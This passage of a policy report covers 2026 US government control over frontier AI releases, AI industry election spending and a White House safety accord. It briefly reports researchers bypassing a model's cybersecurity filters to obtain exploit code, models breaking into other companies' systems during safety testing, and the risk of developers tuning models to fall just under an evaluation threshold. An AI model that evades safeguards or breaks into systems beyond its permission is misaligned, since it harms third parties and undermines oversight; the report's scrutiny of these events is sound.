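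Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In its April announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at this work. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, Mythos Preview had already found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about and that attackers especially value.

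The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reached a similar view. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks on whole networks, according to a statement by Anthropic's Logan Graham quoted in Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, the document in which a developer reports its tests. This was its first model card for a model it was not releasing commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

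### A head start for 200 organisations

Anthropic named the restricted release Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners were three cloud companies (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four hardware makers (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia), the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the programme. The partners were to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had a similar model.

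Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced about 150 new partner organisations based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic had worked with the US government and existing partners beforehand, but it still set the security requirements for new partners. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so any head start would be short.

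The same day, President Trump signed an executive order on early access, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before any other outsider gets it, and may help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement.

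The Federation of American Scientists points out that government agencies both carry out the assessment and choose the partners internally. The NSA has its own uses for a model that finds software flaws, and it began using Mythos in April, according to news reports. The official who decides which models deserve early government attention therefore runs an agency that stands to benefit from access to them.

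### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released its next model on 9 June in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, came with filters that block risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter that barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic shut both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, explains that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*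 (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the letter, so its terms are known mainly from Anthropic.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, one of its largest shareholders and a Glasswing partner. The researchers had bypassed Fable's filters and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older models. Several found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same code, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

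Anthropic was judging its own product and had a lot of revenue at stake. But if the comparison is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers, who could have done the same work with a model already on sale. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's own testing unit, tried Fable's old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong.

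The department also followed little procedure. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export-control law was an awkward basis for the order. Commerce can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, but answers a model has not yet written cannot be shown to anyone, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The department could have tried to list the model itself as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for models.

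On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. According to Fortune (2026), Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his staff had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to important models, provide staff to work beside government evaluators, and supply a "significant" amount of computing power for the government's tests. It said these promises partly continued earlier work, so the order may not have prompted all of them.

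Some observers saw the order as revenge for the military dispute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the suspicion that officials feared the model less than they wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes the government's moves that summer as "mad executive scrambles" rather than malice. Leicht's reading better fits what happened next, because the administration soon held back an OpenAI model too, and OpenAI was on good terms with the Pentagon. But an official with a grudge could have sent the same letter, and Anthropic would have had to obey it just as quickly.

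### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it started with a small group of partners instead, which Sam Altman called "bad news". OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, while RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, describes the government as having vetted them. OpenAI also said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* dates the public release to 9 July, a day after news that the administration had approved it.

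| Model | Who had it first | Who decided | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations from April, about 200 after June's expansion | Anthropic, which consulted the government on the expansion | None |
| Fable 5 | Everyone, for three days | The Commerce Department withdrew it | Again from 1 July |
| Mythos 5 | A few partners, then from 26 June a set of US organisations | Anthropic, then the government as well | None |
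| GPT-5.6 | A small group from 26 June | OpenAI, at the government's request | 9 July |

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the arrangement is voluntary in name only. This seems right about June, at least. A developer that had just watched the government switch off a rival's best product could hardly feel free to refuse a request from the same government. The think tank, which is usually critical of Trump, accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but objects that Congress never gave anyone this power or set limits on it.

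Officials finished the framework by 1 August and went through it with companies at the White House three days later. They did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September. A report that mentions the AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part.

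Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. One participant said the government expects a company to know when it is building such a model. During the 30-day review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials asked companies to submit models as close to release as possible rather than early versions.

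Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the framework's text on 1 September (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). A first batch of 132 pages revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The government reached an agreement with the nonprofit over the documents in September but then declined to produce the important ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

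Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal. The index covers 60 pages, all withheld. Seven are the framework itself, and another seven are a draft executive order that discusses the legal authority for the framework. The remaining 46 are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that name the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government keeps the names secret because it derived them from confidential customer lists submitted to it.

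If officials choose trusted partners from developers' customer lists, an organisation's chance of early access depends partly on whether it already buys from a frontier developer. Using these lists is a practical way to find competent users quickly, but it favours established customers over a small hospital network or a new security firm.

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a developer that knew the NSA's exact test could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker could learn from the test what the agency fears most. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right have asked for the framework to be published. Their letter, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), accepts that some portions may need to stay secret.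 Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the framework applies to them. Publishing that measure and the framework's legal basis would give an attacker little help.

The government has also reduced what the public learns from its own tests. Officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out the June order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

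### Models that only the developer can use

Early access comes after a period in which only the developer's staff can use a model, and no public record shows how long that period usually lasts. Outside testers and Anthropic's teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, so the model must have worked well for at least several weeks by then. The public first got to use a model of Mythos Preview's class when Fable 5 launched, nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. By then, Anthropic's staff had had access to Mythos Preview for more than nine weeks.

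Government review can lengthen the public's wait for a model. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then spent 13 days with trusted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, the public would get the model 43 days after the review began. The developer could keep using it during that time, unless the framework prevents this. According to the August leak, "employees" have limited access to a model under review, but it is unclear whether these are the company's or the government's. If they are the company's, this limit may be the most important rule in the framework, because it would directly restrict augmentation.

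The June withdrawal showed how a restriction can favour the developer. According to Anthropic, the order did not stop the company's American staff from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some evidently did use Fable, because Anthropic trained and tested a new filter for it during those weeks. The order was meant to keep a dangerous capability from foreigners, but for a fortnight it left that capability mainly with the company that had built it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic exploited this, and losing its best product surely hurt the company more than the restriction helped it. The same restriction would be more useful to a company with no urgent need for revenue.

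During such a period, a developer can have the model write code and run experiments for the next one, a loop that Anthropic's business plan depends on. It can also use the chips that would otherwise serve customers. With a model like Mythos, it could search other people's software for flaws and decide whom to tell. Anthropic chose to tell the owners, and Glasswing is good evidence of that. An intelligence agency, or a company that wanted to spy on a rival, might have kept the most useful flaws for itself.

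Models can also cause harm before anyone releases them. By early August, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The White House framework has no process for reporting such incidents to the public, and Congress has passed no law on them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research group, called for mandatory reports and "greater visibility into internal deployments".

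California requires more than the federal government does. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of those risks. The public does not see those summaries. The law covers only catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, so a company could comply while using an internal model to outbid competitors or plan a lobbying campaign.

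The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. But its preamble excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. None of these rules requires a developer to tell the public that it has a much stronger model than the one it sells. Bills before Congress would require more testing and transparency, and one proposal would make companies sell whatever they use internally.

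### Governments that depend on American models

The June order showed other governments that a US official could withdraw a commercial service in an evening. Its ban on foreign nationals covered ministers, hospital technicians and, as written, the British government testers who had just helped check Fable's safeguards. The immediate damage was probably modest, since Anthropic's older models stayed available. Glasswing partners abroad may even have kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not name.

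The order in which access returned may matter more to them. A set of US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still discussing its international partners with the US government. If a German and an American power company ran the same flawed control software, the American one could have started looking for the flaw first, with a better tool, because of where it is based.

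Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) says the framework leaves allies guessing whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) lists another uncertainty, whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a shift in which officials decide, away from "open politics", who may use these models. A foreign parliament has even less influence over such decisions than the US Congress.

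A ministry that relies on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI needs both the company and the US government to keep allowing access. The ministry can sign a contract with the company, but that contract does not bind the Commerce Department. Ukraine's dependence on Starlink was similar, though the main danger there was that one owner would refuse service.

Governments have a few ways to reduce this dependence, and so far they have taken the cheaper ones. Germany has set up an AI Security Institute, according to LawAI. Britain already had one, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) recommends building on its reputation. Developers want good testing, so a government that offers it gives them a reason to share models early. Anthropic had the British institute test Fable 5 before releasing it. But testing a model doesn't give an institute the right to keep access to it,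 and the US government could still forbid future tests.

Open-weight models offer firmer protection, because nobody can withdraw a copy that a ministry has already downloaded. The White House framework also does not restrict them once they are public. Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the work in Amazon's report, comes from a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, so in that case a European user could have had the disputed capability without US permission. But open-weight models are somewhat weaker than the best closed models, and many of the best open ones are Chinese. Chatham House cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models depend on Chinese ones. A government that switched to Chinese models would still rely on a foreign company for its next upgrade.

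A domestic frontier developer would solve more of the problem, but at enormous cost. The EU began planning large public data centres for AI in early 2025, more than a year before the withdrawal, though the withdrawal gave supporters of those plans a better argument.

### Time to repair, or a privilege for a few

The case for restricting a model at first is that it gives defenders a head start. They have to repair a flaw everywhere it occurs, while an attacker needs to find only one place where it hasn't been repaired. If both get the model at the same time, the attacker may well be quicker. By 2 June, Glasswing's partners had used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity.

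But finding flaws does not protect anyone until somebody repairs them, and Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and patching had become the bottleneck. The number of flaws found is therefore a weak measure of how much safer people are. A better measure would be how many flaws had patches, and how many users had installed them, before attackers got a comparable model. A long list of unrepaired flaws may even be dangerous, because a thief who stole it could exploit the flaws without needing the model.

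The government appears to be contributing less to repairs than planned. On 14 July the White House and three departments launched GOLD EAGLE, a voluntary body to coordinate repairs with the AI industry, according to Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026). By September it was relying on an existing platform for reporting flaws rather than the broader system officials had described in July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Commentators doubted that the platform's staff could handle the number of reports AI produces.

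The argument that restricted access is a privilege starts with who received it. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations to need the most advanced cyber tools, but only about 200 had Mythos Preview after the June expansion, or at most one in a thousand. The eleven first partners included some of the richest companies in the world. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could learn to work with the model months before smaller security firms. At least four of the eleven, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, also own shares in Anthropic.

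Anyone choosing 50 organisations purely for public safety would have picked many of the same names, because the largest companies maintain the software that most people use. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update gets the fix. But the partners also benefited, whether or not Anthropic meant to favour them. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's most capable model for general coding when it came out, and what partners learned by using it will be useful to them well beyond security.

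The process for making the rules gave large companies another advantage. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft of the framework, and companies sent back changes. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. They may not need to know the rules, since the framework excludes open models, but a new company building a closed model does, and it has to guess what its established rivals have read.

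The Center for American Progress imagines a more serious abuse, in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but because the names are secret, there would be no evidence if it had. Anthropic has disclosed more than the government, since it named its launch partners and described how it chose the rest, but it has no democratic mandate to choose who gets access.

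Glasswing's early months look more like protection than privilege, in part because Anthropic gave up sales to run it and widened access within two months. For the government's process, the evidence for either reading is weaker. If the purpose is protection, access should widen as rival models catch up and the head start loses its value. So far, access has widened unevenly. Fable 5 gave the public most of the model's other abilities, but Mythos 5.1, a later version, still went only to "a small set of vetted organizations", according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

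The government could easily reduce much of the suspicion by publishing the names of each model's trusted partners some months after its general release. By then an attacker would learn little from the names. Developers might still object, since rivals could see from the list who their best customers are.

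## Election spending by AI companies and investors in 2025 and 2026

The White House wrote its framework for early access without asking Congress for a law, but Congress and the state legislatures can still write stricter or looser rules. Since 2025, AI companies, their executives and their investors have spent heavily to influence who gets elected to these legislatures. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

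### The fight over state laws

The two sides disagree most about preemption, meaning federal law or policy that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove this moratorium. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, explains the vote in Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* by saying that people want AI but also want protection from abuse.

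Supporters revived the idea in November, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill. In December President Trump issued an executive order instead. In it, he told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one can only work if judges side with the Justice Department or state legislators back down.

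The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia campaigned against AI super PACs in his run for the state Senate and won his race in June.

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to pass a law overriding state AI laws and failed, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said in July that overriding state laws would be the foundation of anything his party did on AI. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the Democrats' commission on AI, said both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for a deal that replaces state laws with a federal standard. CNBC thought Congress was unlikely to pass any AI law in 2026.

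### Who paid, and what they wanted

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025, less than two months after the Senate vote. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules instead of state laws. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker based on Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings, the network raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million of it in 50 races.

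Three households gave $75 million of that. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. OpenAI itself is not among the named donors.

The network itself gives a higher total, claiming to have raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Some of the difference may be money for its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not have to name its donors. The filings are also less informative than they appear about where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges breaks the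 disclosure rules.

Public First, the rival network, supports stronger safeguards and opposes federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts safeguards at least as strong. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the network. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to the nonprofit behind it, Public First Action, and another $20 million in July. By then the nonprofit had announced a total of $80 million. It does not disclose its other donors.

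It is unclear how much of Anthropic's money reached the elections. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the first gift as money to back candidates. In July Anthropic (2026) wrote that both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". But a restricted gift can free other donors' money for campaigns by paying for a group's policy work. Citation Needed's *Public First* says that Public First Action gave $1 million to the network's super PACs on 24 February, twelve days after Anthropic announced its first donation. Anthropic's staff also gave the super PACs about $3.2 million of their own money, including $1 million from Dario Amodei.

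Meta, which owns Facebook and also trains AI models, focused on state elections. It put $65 million into two super PACs to elect state candidates friendly to the technology industry, mainly in California, according to AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026). An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, listed both super PACs as dormant and put spending by all of Meta's committees at $1.9 million. California legislators may still have taken the unspent money as a warning, though nobody has shown that they did.

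Leading the Future and Public First are closer on policy than their advertisements suggest. Both accept some rules, especially to protect children online, and Carson told CNBC that federal preemption of state laws would be natural if the federal government passed a comprehensive law.

Each network says its aims serve the public. Leading the Future cites economic growth and national security. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) argued that the policies it supports would bring more scrutiny of companies like itself. Citation Needed mentions critics who suspect that those policies would help Anthropic's business. Anthropic could be seeking both public benefit and a business advantage, since a safety rule it already follows would cost its rivals more. But on each side, at most a few dozen people supplied nearly all of the money whose source is public.

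### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, a law that requires large AI developers to report dangerous incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. The district is so heavily Democratic that the party's June primary would in effect decide the race.

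By March Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on advertisements against Bores. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that a poll still put him first with 20%, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member and former Nadler aide. The lead was too small to mean much, and the poll came from Public First Action, which wanted Bores to win. In early June Fortune (2026) wrote that the spending seemed to have lifted his campaign by helping him present himself as the candidate who wanted to regulate a technology that worries many Americans. In one commercial break during a televised debate, three of the five advertisements were about him.

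Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending for him range from about $13 million (NOTUS, *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*) to $19 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). The lower figure covers only Public First's network, while some higher ones include other groups, such as a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Lasher had help from outside the AI industry, including $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who once employed him.

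Lasher won on 23 June. He had 39% to Bores's 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). In his victory speech, he told the AI companies he would not be "taking my cues from either of you", and he promised to pursue the same kind of AI regulation as Bores.

Neither network got what it paid for. Public First's side spent roughly twice as much as its opponents and lost. Leading the Future helped defeat Bores, but the winner, Lasher, has much the same AI policy. The result doesn't show whether the advertisements changed any votes. If the attacks lowered Bores's share by five points and the supporting advertisements raised it by five, he would have finished where he would have with no AI money. Rogelberg also notes that Lasher was expected to win anyway.

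Leading the Future may have meant its attacks to influence other politicians more than Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks wanted to show legislators that anyone who pushes AI rules without the industry's input can expect attacks from Leading the Future and help from Public First. If so, the $8.2 million could have been well spent even though Lasher agrees with Bores, but only if it made legislators elsewhere more cautious.

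### Safe seats and close races

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores. By early July, 25 of the 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries had taken place had won, as had everyone Public First backed except Bores. But most of these candidates were incumbents, who nearly always win.

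White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy and illustrates it with figures for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network, on which Leading the Future is modelled. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92% in 2026. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, and about half of its money went to candidates who lost.

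In the general election, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races. The candidates they backed in close races usually lost. The table lists AI money in the competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. Most of the figures come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, but the South Carolina sum is Citation Needed's later count. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group separate from the two main networks.

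| Race | AI money | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, $5.2 million | For Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | For Rhett Marques (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
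| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | For Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

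All seven losing candidates whom these groups supported were Republicans, in a year when Democrats won control of Congress. The party's poor results overall could explain these defeats, even if AI played no part. *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that other rich donors also did badly, including Elon Musk, whose candidate in Texas lost.

There is some evidence that voters reacted against AI in particular. Annie Andrews, who called her opponent "Data Center Darline", won in South Carolina, and on the same day voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats in key races. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Anthropic cited another poll in which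 69% of Americans thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI.

People can dislike AI without basing their vote on it, however. Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues and found that AI had risen in importance faster than any other but still ranked 29th. The noise of a nearby data centre and its effect on electricity bills probably influence votes more than AI regulation in general does. The super PACs seem to have understood that AI is a weak election issue. Fortune (2026) found that their advertisements in the Illinois primaries only occasionally mentioned the industries paying for them.

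Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million unspent. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Changes to the laws themselves

The companies have had more visible success with the wording of state legislation. The clearest case is SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from advanced models. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to legislators asking for changes, including the removal of the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had happened. The legislature made that change and several others the following month, and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, publicly credited Anthropic. Anyone can check this by comparing the letter with the two versions of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

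Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. The California law covers catastrophic risks from internal models, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, protects employees who raise concerns, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, including the maximum fine for a first violation, which fell from $10 million to $1 million. CNBC reports that the changes brought the act closer to California's law and that Leading the Future then supported it, while still spending millions to defeat the sponsor of the stricter version.

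The texts show that the act became weaker in a way the industry welcomed, but they don't prove that the industry caused the change, since a governor might reasonably want New York's rules to match California's. A draft from a company's lawyers with the same wording, or a record of what Hochul's staff heard in meetings, would be better evidence of the cause. Campaign money is an unlikely explanation, because Leading the Future spent nearly all of the $8.2 million it used against Bores after Hochul had signed the act.

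Evidence about federal policy is weaker still. The Brennan Center (2025), a legal institute that favours limits on money in politics, found that much of Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 echoed points industry lobbyists had been making. But officials who already wanted deregulation might have written a similar plan without any lobbying.

### Looking for influence elsewhere

Spending on lobbying is small compared with spending on elections. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported roughly $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025, and Meta reported about $26 million. Drug makers together report well over $300 million a year. Leading the Future spent more on attacking one House candidate than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying the federal government in all of 2025. Among other things, the disclosures omit state lobbying and most advertising about policy. They also don't measure the value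 of the expertise that officials seek from the companies.

Cryptocurrency companies are the better comparison for election money. They spent about $170 million on the midterms, roughly twice as much as the AI groups. After they spent heavily in 2024, Congress passed a major law they wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to ordinary currencies. The AI networks hoped to repeat this. But the president also wanted that law, so the crypto industry's super PACs may have contributed less to its passage than the AI networks assume.

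An experiment can separate the effect of money from a politician's existing views. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told a randomly chosen set of offices that the attendees were donors, and those offices made senior officials available three to four times as often as the others did. This is good evidence that donations buy access, but it doesn't show that they change votes.

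A vote on preemption in the next Congress would test the effect of this spending more directly. Leading the Future spent $10.6 million supporting Democrats, including Ritchie Torres of New York and Ben McAdams of Utah. Every Democratic senator opposed the moratorium in 2025, so the party's starting position is fairly clear. If Democrats the network supported vote for preemption much more often than colleagues from similar districts with similar records on technology, the money probably helped, either by changing minds or by electing people who already agreed. Statements the candidates made before the first advertisement ran would help show which of these happened.

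## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence: companies that police themselves

While Congress argued over national AI rules, President Trump and six companies agreed on safety commitments that no legislature had voted on. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, has one page of text and one page of signatures. Trump signed it with the heads of five companies (Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang) and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

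"Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Trump issued an executive order the same day telling federal agencies to use the term. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* that the order defines the term exactly as existing law defines artificial intelligence, and that it does not mention risk.

### Four layers and no enforcer

Each company promised four layers of controls and audits. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases most of the accord's text. The accord had no timetable, so the companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

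| Layer | What each company promised in September | What it agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop them hacking into systems | A published roadmap by 31 December 2026 and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | To check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | A team by 31 December 2026 |
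| Outside auditor or evaluator | To have the controls assessed independently | An auditor hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent committee of the board | To receive the teams' and auditors' reports and see that problems are fixed | To "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", but that they would carry them out whether or not a law required it.

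The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks these promises, and the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, not to any public body. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not name any. Each company polices itself, since nothing in the accord lets one signatory inspect another. However, Trump told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" and called the accord "morally binding", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

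The auditors' task is also narrow. They assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. More importantly, all four layers deal with models that misbehave. If a developer's leaders used an internal model to plan a lobbying campaign, or tilted its answers towards their own politics, the model would be doing what they wanted, and an auditor checking for hacking and biological weapons would have no reason to object.

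The first layer covers training as well as deployment, so auditors should learn something about a model before its release. But they report to a committee whose independence depends on who controls the company. Anthropic already has a safety committee of directors chosen by its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and those directors could help dismiss the chief executive. At SpaceX, only Musk can remove himself, so a committee could tell him about a problem but not make him fix it.

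### The break-ins before the accord

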